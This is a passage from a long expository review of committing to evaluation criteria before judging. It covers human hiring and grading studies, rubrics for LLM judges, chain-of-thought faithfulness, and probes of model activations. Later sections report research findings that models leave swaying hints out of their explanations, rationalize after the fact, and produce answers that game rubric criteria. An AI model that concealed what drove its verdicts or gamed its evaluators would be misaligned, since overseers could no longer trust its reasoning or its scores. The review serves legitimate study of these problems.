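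The original bias against women did not replicate. Male evaluators instead rated female applicants for police chief slightly higher than male ones, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Making men feel objective raised their ratings of women, the opposite of what the 2007 paper would lead us to expect. Overall, the applicant's gender did not affect how important participants thought the criteria were, but those who saw themselves as highly objective shifted the criteria in favor of women.

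Few of the scientists surveyed expected this result. The team asked 194 scientists to forecast it, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Their average forecast was a male advantage of 0.36 standard deviations.

Tierney and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that people have learned what such experiments test. Participants who had been in a similar study before tended to favor women, as did those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Men may also have been afraid of looking sexist. When the researchers first threatened some men's self-image, those men favored neither women nor men. The team calls its attempt to combine these findings highly speculative.

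The original experiments were small, so their results may have been flukes. It's also possible that the effect was real among students in the early 2000s but doesn't hold for people after the #MeToo movement. A single replication fifteen years later is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Either way, the 2005 paper is not reliable evidence of how evaluators treat women today.

The team did not re-run the commitment experiment, so no large replication has tested the claim that rating criteria first removes bias. Re-running it would be harder than it sounds, because the experiment can't show that the procedure removes bias against women if participants don't have that bias. A good test would need to start with a preference that reliably appears when people see the case first.

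The replication also gives a reason to doubt that commitment would remove every preference. On the whole, men slightly favored the female applicant, but the team found no overall effect of gender on the criteria or on how people perceived the applicants' characteristics. If those measures were good enough to detect a small shift, the men's preference must have arisen at the final decision, and fixing the weights in advance would not have removed it.

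### Choosing a research method before seeing the results

Tierney and colleagues also report a 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, a member of their team, which provides evidence that commitment can work on a larger scale. It tested a different kind of judgment by asking how people evaluate research comparing day care with care at home. The research used either random assignment, in which chance decides which children go to day care, or statistical matching, which compares children already in day care with similar children who are not.

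People who learned the results before judging the methods tended to reject a study that contradicted what they already believed, and to find fault with its method. Ebersole asked other participants to say which method they considered most valid before they learned the results. He had registered the prediction that this would reduce the bias, and it did. Tierney and colleagues write in one place that committing to a method first eliminated the bias and in another that it attenuated it, so it is safer to conclude that it made the bias substantially smaller.

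This is the closest thing to independent support for Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment. The sample was large, the bias was there to begin with, and the same change in order reduced it. But the result has the same ambiguity, because the people who chose a method first had committed to it and also didn't yet know which method would give the answer they expected.

Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied people who believed that home care was better for children but planned to use day care themselves. These people favored whichever method made day care look harmless, so they seemed to be bending their standards toward what they *hoped* was true. In Ebersole's larger sample, such people instead favored the method that supported what they *believed*. Parents, who had more at stake, were no more biased than people who only planned to have children. Prior commitment reduced the influence of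 beliefs, but because hopes had no influence in this sample, the study could not show whether commitment would reduce their influence too.

Doubting a surprising result is often reasonable. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 20 kilograms, the adult should conclude that the scale is broken. Similarly, someone with good evidence that home care is better might reasonably lower their opinion of a method that finds the opposite. A strict commitment to criteria fixed in advance would forbid this even when it is justified. But it would also stop people from dismissing every inconvenient study for a different fault in its method, a habit that means they can never learn they were wrong.

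### Rubrics in classrooms and hiring committees

Teachers and employers usually give evaluators a rubric rather than asking each one to declare weights. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn describes an experiment that tested whether a rubric helps. He recruited 1,549 American teachers online and showed them a short piece of writing by a second-grade boy about his weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, Dashawn or Connor, which was meant to suggest that the writer was Black or white.

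The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no explanation of what those levels meant. About 35% of those who read about Connor rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% of those who read about Dashawn, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. On a new screen, the teachers then rated the same writing with a rubric that asked how well the writer recounted an event. Its four ratings ran from failing to recount an event to providing a well-elaborated account. About 37% of both groups gave the writing one of the top two ratings.

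Quinn concludes that stereotypes seem to have less influence when specific criteria are established in advance. However, the study did not test prior commitment, because the teachers had already read the piece and rated it once before they saw the rubric. Their first ratings favored Connor, but this preference did not carry over to their second ratings a few minutes later. In this case, a clear question seems to have been enough, even though no one had committed to criteria before reading.

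One explanation is that the rubric left the teachers little to decide. "At grade level" might refer to spelling, handwriting, creativity or organization, and a teacher can emphasize whichever one fits a first impression. The rubric named a single criterion and described what each rating required. Also, although the teachers knew which boy they were rating, Quinn had written the rubric without reference to either one.

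The rubric may look better than it is, though. Quinn cannot rule out that a four-point scale hides differences that a seven-point scale reveals. The task was short and had no time limit, and the teachers did not know the child. Teachers can also agree more easily on whether a boy has recounted an event than on whether he writes well. If a school wants to know how well he writes, the rubric makes scores more consistent by measuring something narrower.

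Hiring is a harder test because a committee can't judge a professor on one criterion. Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) studied an engineering department that adopted a rubric for faculty hiring. The department hired eight men and one woman in the eight years before the rubric, and six men and three women in the four years after. That is a difference of two people, and the researchers say they cannot attribute all of it to the rubric, since other things may have changed too.

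The department's professors rated 62 semifinalists from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (4) in six categories, including research productivity, teaching and contributions to diversity. Productivity was the easiest to check against outside evidence. The men had published an average of 16.8 articles and the women 16.7, but the men's average productivity score was 3.5 and the women's was 3.1. Among candidates with the same number of articles and years since their doctorate, women scored 0.36 points lower than men.

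The gap was wider for some candidates when the researchers instead used the H-index, which combines output and citations. (A researcher with an H-index of 12 has 12 papers with at least 12 citations each.) Among candidates with the lowest values, who were mostly junior, men scored about 0.7 points higher than women with the same index and seniority. The gap closed only at an H-index of about 17.5, well above the average of 12.4.

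Blair-Loy and colleagues interpret these gaps as gender bias. That is plausible, but the number of articles doesn't measure their quality. Gender, seniority and the number of articles together explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores, so the professors were evidently responding to other factors, some of which may have been legitimate. The written comments are consistent with the researchers' interpretation but don't prove it. About a third of the men received standout praise, such as "outstanding productivity and quality", compared with 9% of the women.

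Here the criteria were set early and were the same for everyone, but the scores still showed a disparity. Uhlmann and Cohen's students had changed the weights and left the scores alone. These professors seem to have done something closer to the reverse, and declaring the weights in advance would not have helped, because fixed weights pass on any bias in the scores. It could even have widened the gap. Women scored lower than men on productivity but higher on contributions to diversity, 2.8 to 2.5. If the two categories had counted equally, the average total would have been 3.0 for men and 2.95 for women. If the department had committed to giving productivity four fifths of the weight, the averages would have been 3.3 and 3.04.

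The form set no weights. It asked for an overall impression as a separate category, and men and women scored about the same on it. The researchers suggest that the professors may have let the women's advantage on diversity offset their lower research scores. This could have corrected an unfairness, or it could have been another case of adjusting the weights after seeing the candidates, and nobody can tell which without weights on record.

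The department also changed how it discussed candidates. Each meeting began with a colleague presenting everyone's scores and comments without names, so that the first person to speak, often a senior man, could not set the tone. In a survey that just over half of the professors answered, most said this made people focus more on objective criteria. Some said it let them spend their time on the candidates they disagreed about, who were disproportionately women. 47% of the female semifinalists became finalists, compared with 37% of the men, and the new meeting format may have helped the women as much as the form did.

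Although universities have widely recommended rubrics, Culpepper and White-Lewis (2023) also find little evidence in the wider literature that rubrics improve faculty hiring. The studies with good results combined rubrics with other measures. Blair-Loy and colleagues knew of only one study, Uhlmann and Cohen's, showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias in evaluating candidates.

The department's rubric did have one advantage over a simple vote, because it let people compare the professors' opinion of a woman's productivity with the number of articles she had published. Such a comparison can reveal a problem even if the rubric did nothing to prevent it, so Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend that every rubric include at least one category that a department can check against an independent number.

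But it depends on having a fair number. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech argue in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit* that scientists' shared ideas of what makes a good scientist distort both the metrics and the design of rubrics. Fixing criteria before seeing the candidates doesn't prevent this, because the people who write the criteria share those ideas.

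### When naming criteria makes a choice worse

People can bend good criteria, but trying to state criteria can also make their choices worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from very good to very bad. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (average correlation 0.55), while students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam barely agreed with them (0.11).

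Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they think of whatever is easy to put into words and sounds plausible, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their preference to fit. The students sincerely followed the poor criteria they had stated, rather than defending a verdict they had already reached.

In a second experiment, students made a more consequential choice, between university courses. Some analyzed their reasons, while others rated how much each piece of information about every course affected their interest. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Rating every attribute had made the courses seem more alike, much as useless details about Robert's social life had pulled predictions of his grades toward the average.

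The second group's task closely resembles filling in a long rubric, so the result counts against using one, though more for some decisions than others. The experts who ranked the jams also used explicit criteria, such as sweetness and aroma. These criteria helped them because they were trained tasters who had learned which qualities matter and how to recognize them, while the students had to invent their criteria on the spot.

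Stating criteria is therefore most likely to do harm when the judge is inexperienced, the choice depends on taste or an overall impression, and the qualities that matter are hard to name. A student choosing jam meets all three conditions, and a new editor choosing short stories probably does too. The risk is lower for a police department choosing a chief, because it can check the records of earlier chiefs to see which qualifications went with doing the job well. The department also chooses on behalf of a city's residents, who have a stronger claim to know the reasons than anyone has to know why a student picked a jam.

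Wilson and Schooler's students gave their reasons with the jams in front of them, so their criteria were neither blind nor binding. Fixing the criteria before the tasting would have kept the students from favoring a particular jam. But chunkiness would have been no better a guide to quality, and anyone who noticed the mistake while tasting could not have corrected it.

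## Ways of putting criteria before an AI verdict, and what they do for accuracy

The students who tasted jam had to invent criteria on the spot and came up with poor ones, as language models often do. Anyone who sets up an LLM judge therefore has to ask both whether its criteria are good and whether something in the case could have biased them.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, sorts them by whether their criteria come from the task, models' outputs, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. For keeping bias out, the source of the criteria matters less than what the model has read by the time they exist. The table compares three common procedures with a newer one described in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

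| Procedure | What the model has read before the criteria exist | Are the criteria blind? |
|---|---|---|
| People write the rubric | Nothing | Yes, if its authors have not seen the answers |
| The model writes criteria from the task alone | The question | Yes |
| The model writes criteria after reading the answers | The question and the answers | No |
| Open Rubric System | A general guide, the question, the answers and a list of their differences | Only the guide is |

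### Four procedures, step by step

Suppose a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, but gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate. The other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The case comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, who had people write a rubric for each question without seeing any answers. A judge's prompt with a rubric like theirs could look like this:

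> Below are a user's question and two answers. For each answer, reply yes or no to three checks. (1) Does it point out that the interest rate is missing? (2) Does it avoid calculating a total from a guessed rate? (3) Does it ask for the rate? Then choose the answer that passes more checks.
>
> [question] [answer A] [answer B]

The model reads the rubric and the answers together, but it does not choose the criteria. It can still misapply or ignore the rubric.

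Many developers instead use one general rubric for every question. A sample prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) has the judge score accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness from 1 to 5. Such a rubric is easy to write and is written without seeing the answers, but it leaves the judge a lot of room to interpret the criteria. For example, a judge could easily decide that the answer with a total is more complete.

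Writing a separate rubric for every question takes people a long time, so developers often have the model do it:

> Read the question and the two answers below. First list the four criteria that matter most for a good answer to this question, and give each one a weight. Then score both answers on each criterion and choose the better one.
>
> [question] [answer A] [answer B]

As in the police department's prompt, the model writes its criteria before its verdict but after seeing the answers. If the confident total in answer B makes the model favor B, it can also make the model treat "gives a concrete figure" as an important criterion. Moving the instruction to the top of the prompt would not help, since the answers would still be in the context when the model wrote its list. Blinding the model to the answers requires asking for the criteria in a separate conversation that contains only the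 question.

The Open Rubric System goes the other way and deliberately shows the model both answers first. A general guide, which Jia and colleagues call a meta-rubric, sets out how to write criteria, which kinds to prioritize and which failures are unacceptable. The guide stays the same for every case. For each pair of answers, the model lists the differences that matter, then writes criteria with weights to suit those differences. It compares the answers on each criterion with a number v from −2 to 2, where a positive number favors the first answer. A calculation outside the model then combines the numbers:

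result = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Jia and colleagues argue that no fixed rubric can anticipate which qualities will matter in a particular comparison. On four benchmarks, their system outperformed the reward models and trained judges they compared it with, but these results compare whole systems, so they can't show how much of the gain came from reading the answers before setting criteria.

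Computing the total outside the model stops it from naming a winner that its own scores don't support. But the model chooses the weights after reading both answers, so it can still pick weights that favor one of them. In the savings case, suppose the model gives "notices the missing rate" a weight of 3 and a score of +2, and gives "provides a usable figure" a weight of 5 and a score of −1. The result is (6 − 5) / 8, or about 0.13, and the answer that asks for the rate wins. If the second weight were 7, the result would be (6 − 7) / 10, or −0.1, and the other answer would win.

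### What a good rubric is worth

RubricBench contains 1,147 questions, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The human rubrics have two to ten yes-or-no checks. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts.

With no rubric, GPT-5.1 picked the preferred answer 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Its accuracy was 54.6% with criteria it wrote from the question alone and 82.9% with the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues found similar results in six other models. Accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

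The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for pairs that mislead judges. In many pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident, or at least one and a half times as long. Still, the judge was the same model in each comparison, so the difference must come from the criteria.

Generating more rubrics did not make up for poor criteria. Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57% accuracy however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75.4% with two checks drawn at random from each human rubric. The generated criteria were often about the wrong things. Across five ways of generating them, they covered between 26% and 54% of the human checks, and more than half of them matched no human check. For the savings question, the model's rubric checked whether the calculation was correct, so the answer that guessed a rate of 3% passed and the one that asked for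 the rate failed.

It is less clear whether criteria a model writes itself improve its accuracy. All seven judges in RubricBench scored higher with them, with gains ranging from under 2 points to 19. But in *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), five judges on the same benchmark averaged 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% without. GPT-4o-mini, tested in both studies, rose from 40.2% to 46.7% in the first and fell from 56.1% to 51.8% in the second. Its scores without a rubric differ by 16 points on the same questions, presumably because the researchers worded their prompts differently, so a gain of a few points is weak evidence that the criteria help.

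On three more ordinary benchmarks, self-written rubrics clearly lowered accuracy. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. Sun and colleagues think the generated criteria override a decent overall impression without replacing it with anything more precise. Something similar seems to have happened to the jam tasters.

### Seeing some answers, but not the ones to be judged

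One reason for poor criteria is that the model writes them without seeing how the answers differ. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria that a model wrote from the question alone with criteria it wrote after also reading eight sample answers. The tests were JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs of answers in areas such as reasoning and coding, and PPE, a large collection of human preferences. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

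| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Criteria from the question alone | Criteria with sample answers in view | Refined criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 42.9 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 41.5 | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 70.9 |

Writing criteria from the question alone lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding sample answers recovered most of that loss, but accuracy was higher than with no rubric in only one of the four rows. The last column shows the results after Shen and colleagues refined the criteria further. If more than two of the sample answers met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones. The researchers also dropped criteria that overlapped or that favored a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and adjusted the weights so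 that related criteria did not count twice.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the sample answers, so the model saw what answers to the question tend to look like but wrote its criteria without reading the two it would have to compare. This blinding was a little weaker on JudgeBench, because GPT-4o had also written the answers in the pairs. A police department could use the same approach by writing its criteria after reading last year's applications but before reading this year's.

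In a second test, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (*Rubricon*, 2026) took a model that other researchers had trained to write rubrics and measured how closely its rubrics' rankings of answers matched those from experts' rubrics. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. On everyday consumer tasks, adding example answers raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.30. It also rose on health questions and on finance and law, though there the model also received expert-written material. It fell on a fourth benchmark, which had only 28 tasks, too few to conclude much.

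Criteria from similar cases also help. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote individual rubrics. When a model wrote rubrics from the question alone, the resulting scores correlated at 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for other questions, picked at random, raised the correlation to 0.47, and choosing similar questions raised it to 0.55. These examples show the model what experts cared about in similar cases without giving it any information about the answer to be graded.

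One question came from a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric deducted 10 points if an answer told her to do maneuvers that nobody in labor can do on herself. The model's own rubric was sensible but vague, and partly backwards, since it deducted 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". If such errors were common, they may help explain why the average score was slightly below zero under the model's rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians'.

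Dhole and Agichtein also compared human criteria at different levels of detail. Judges were best at telling good answers from bad ones when they used rubrics specific to the question. A set of 37 criteria shared across many questions also beat having no rubric. Coarser criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, often produced ties because both answers met them. The test was easy, however, because physicians wrote the good answers, while a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions, which is the kind of fault a specific rubric would catch.

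Detailed criteria matter less when the judge has an answer key. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models mark 600 answers to hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answers provided. The models were 96.5% accurate on average, and a long prompt with principles, steps and examples barely changed that, but it did make them stricter. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers marked right, compared with 52.4% with the long prompt. The researchers settled most of the correct verdicts by near-unanimous vote among the same judges, so the accuracy figure may be too high, but the shift in strictness is too large for this to explain.

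### Principles that a reward model writes for itself

Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and some now write their own criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes principles for judging the answers to a question after reading them but before evaluating them. It then criticizes each answer in light of those principles and gives it a score from 1 to 10.

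Before training this model, the researchers checked whether principles help. GPT-4o wrote principles and used them to score the answers, four times for each item, and the researchers kept the principles whose scores agreed with the known right answer. They then tested two models with no principles, with principles each model wrote itself, and with the filtered GPT-4o principles. The figures are again percentages correct.

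| Model and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, difficult chat | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, following instructions | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The models' own principles made almost no difference in three of the four rows, while filtered principles helped in all of them. Liu and colleagues are probably right to conclude that good principles lead to better scores, but the filter used the answer key, which no judge has in practice. It also kept any principle that came with the right verdict, including any that GPT-4o might have made up to suit an answer it already preferred. Gemma's filtered principles came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, which may account for some of Gemma's gain.

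Training can provide some of the benefit without the answer key. It rewarded the model when it gave the best answer the highest score and penalized it otherwise, so that the model would learn to write principles that tend to lead to correct verdicts. The trained model averaged 69.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. Sampling 32 sets of principles and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0%.

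The 2.4-point difference suggests that the principles contribute to accuracy. However, the reward depended only on the verdict, so it was the same whether a principle led the model to the right answer or merely accompanied it. For some of the earlier training examples, the researchers told the model which answer was best before it wrote anything. This left it less need to work out the answer, and they noticed that it sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

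### Reasons first or score first

The studies that directly tested order are older and varied the placement of reasons rather than criteria. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) compared prompts that put the analysis before the rating with prompts that put the rating first. The analysis-first prompts did better on 85% of the evaluation metrics. When the rating came first, the reasons that followed sometimes didn't match it.

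*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that the order in which a judge writes its reasons and score can change the score. GPT-4 gave a collection of dialogues an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment did not include human ratings, so it doesn't show which average is more accurate. Scores from two judges may not be comparable if one wrote its reasons first and the other wrote its score first.

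Current judge prompts often ask for reasons both before and after the verdict. The sample prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts a justification for each criterion before the scores, but it also has a "reasoning" field after the winner, and what the model writes there cannot have influenced the verdict.

### Revising criteria without bending them

People often don't know what they want until they have seen some cases, but a strict rule of fixing all criteria in advance assumes that they do. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people who grade language models' outputs revise their criteria as they grade. Someone who has never seen a model invent an interest rate is unlikely to write a check for it, but once they have seen it happen, it would be unreasonable to leave the check out.

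An honest revision can look identical to a rationalization. If a hiring panel adds "leadership" to its criteria after reading A's file, it may have noticed something important or it may want to hire A, and the panel itself may not know which.

One reply is to revise the criteria on trial cases and then freeze them before the real ones arrive. The panel can argue over last year's applications without being able to tailor the criteria to a particular current applicant. This gives up only the requirement that people get their criteria right the first time, since the panel still sets them before seeing the real cases and must then follow them.

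Sun and colleagues developed a method for LLM judges that selects the criteria for each question before the system sees any answers. They started with about 36,600 past comparisons between a preferred answer and another. They asked a model which criterion would tell the two answers apart, rather than what makes a good answer. They then tested the resulting criteria on the comparisons and added new ones to deal with pairs that the criteria got wrong or barely got right. After three rounds, they froze the criteria and their weights. For each new question, the system picks six criteria from this frozen collection.

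With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% it scored with human rubrics. The frozen collection also worked for four other judges without retraining. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the researchers weighted the six criteria equally, so a panel that settles its criteria on trial cases but sets the weights later may lose most of the benefit.

The trial comparisons came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the criteria may still reflect preferences particular to that collection. The frozen criteria also made little difference on the three ordinary benchmarks, scoring 87.2% compared with 87.0% without a rubric. They seem to help mainly where a judge's initial verdict is unreliable.

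Tkachenko and colleagues' system, Rubricon, also revises rubrics using one set of example answers and then tests them on another, which includes answers from newer models than the one that wrote the rubric. The average correlation with experts' rubrics rose from 0.36 for the first selected draft to 0.41 after one round of revision and 0.43 after two. The researchers still recommend that experts review the resulting rubrics.

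Trial cases also help remove criteria. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) extracted reusable criteria from past preferences and found that some, such as length, distinguished the answers in many pairs without predicting which one people preferred. Dropping criteria that did not predict the preferred answer raised judges' average accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%.

A drawback of freezing the criteria is that it gives people and models a fixed target. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria in response to these failures only reduced the rate to 36.0%.

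A frozen list will also miss some criteria. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. One answer gave four tips, and the other returned the revised statement. Sun and colleagues' system chose the tips for their clear structure because its collection had no criterion for whether an answer had done what the user asked. Someone who notices such a gap halfway through a real set of cases should add the criterion, but then has to rescore every case, including those where the old list gave a result they liked.

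## Whether the model has already decided, and whether it can change its mind

Good criteria can improve a verdict only while it is still open. If the police department's model has already settled on applicant A by the time it writes its criteria, the criteria may simply list A's strengths.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in chains of thought rather than in lists of criteria. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post hoc if the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. Post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons produced the decision. For example, a model might reject an applicant at once for lacking a required license and then give that as its reason.

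### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One test is to plant a hint in the question the model is asked and check whether its explanation mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues' hints included crediting an answer to an authority and arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the answers formed a pattern. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

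Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do better on this test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a hint influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest.

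A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in the models' thinking in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers they wrote for the user in only 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know about the hint. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, a hiring panel that reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

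How candid a model's reasoning looks is a poor guide to how easily the model can be swayed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) added biasing text to grade-school math problems. The added text rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one, at similar rates for GPT-4o (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.2%). But Claude's reasoning mentioned the text 75% of the time, and GPT-4o's only 13%.

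Hint tests can only detect biases that somebody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models without planting any, using 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions. The second question in each pair reversed the first, so a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and gave the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The prejudiced participants in the college admissions experiment similarly changed which qualification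 mattered most.

The researchers counted a pair as contradictory only if the model was far more accurate on one question than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that kind. By this strict standard, the rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these contradictions may not be rationalization, since a reworded question can lead a model to recall different facts. But in the typical model, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18% of the contradictory pairs, which differences in recall cannot explain.

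The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the questions were factual, which makes contradictions easy to see. Arcuschin and colleagues expect unfaithful reasoning to be harder to detect when several answers are defensible, as when a department chooses between two good applicants.

### Cutting or replacing the reasoning

If the reasoning produces the answer, removing or changing the reasoning should change the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also showed the unfinished reasoning to another model and asked whether the reasoning had indicated an answer yet.

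On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the interrupted models could often give their eventual answer from the start, well before the other model could find one in the text. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their early answers were close to guesses and improved as the reasoning went on. The contrast was clearest in DeepSeek-R1, which seems to have produced much of its reasoning on easy questions after settling on an answer, but to have used its reasoning on hard questions to reach one.

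Choosing between applicants is neither recall nor graduate-level science, so it is hard to say which it would resemble. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models tended to give the same answer with and without reasoning when they already had a strong belief, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their belief was weak. If this carries over to hiring, a model's explanation will be least reliable when the applicants are nearly tied.

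*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families would change their correct answers on four yes-or-no tasks when their reasoning was removed or altered. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When the researchers instead substituted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the task of spotting anachronisms, even though reasoning had helped least with that task.

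So the models' answers hardly depended on their own reasoning but often followed reasoning supplied to them. If criteria work the same way, a verdict might change little when the model writes its own criteria but could change when it is given someone else's. That would fit the RubricBench results, where human criteria improved accuracy much more than the judges' own did, although the human criteria were also better.

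### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A language model's layers turn each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as the model's eventual answer. If a probe can predict the answer at the last token of the prompt, it does so before the model has written any reasoning.

The usual score for a probe is the probability that it ranks a random case that ended in "yes" above a random case that ended in "no". A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

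In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or respond without one. For the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the probes scored above 0.90 on both sets of test questions before the models had done any reasoning. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

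Cox and colleagues found early answers too, but less so where reasoning was useful. These are their results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
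| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On logical deduction, the probes for the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78. This makes sense if the models work out those answers while they write.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain, and found that they decided much later. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes scored no higher than 0.68, statistically no better than a text-only classifier (0.63). At the end, they scored 0.976, but the paper warns that a probe at that point may only be picking up what the model has just written in its explanation. Early decisions are common, but some models seem to decide late on some tasks.

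Even if a model clearly leans one way early on, its later reasoning may still affect the decision. A colleague who has read both files might predict that the department will choose A, because A has twice the experience, before anyone has decided. A probe may be making the same kind of prediction, which is why *Why2Speak* compared its probes with a text-only classifier. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that a probe can show that a model represents some information, but not that the model uses it.

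A model can also abandon an early leaning. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. It first favored the answer that was right for Python 2, and its internal confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Its reasoning then identified the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. In Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, the probes were nearly perfect for all five models, but misleading reasoning could still reverse most of the answers.

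To find out whether the leaning has any influence, researchers can alter it. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations for cases that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average for cases that didn't, and called the difference v. While the model was running, they replaced its activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets how hard they push and in which direction. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the direction and the test. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

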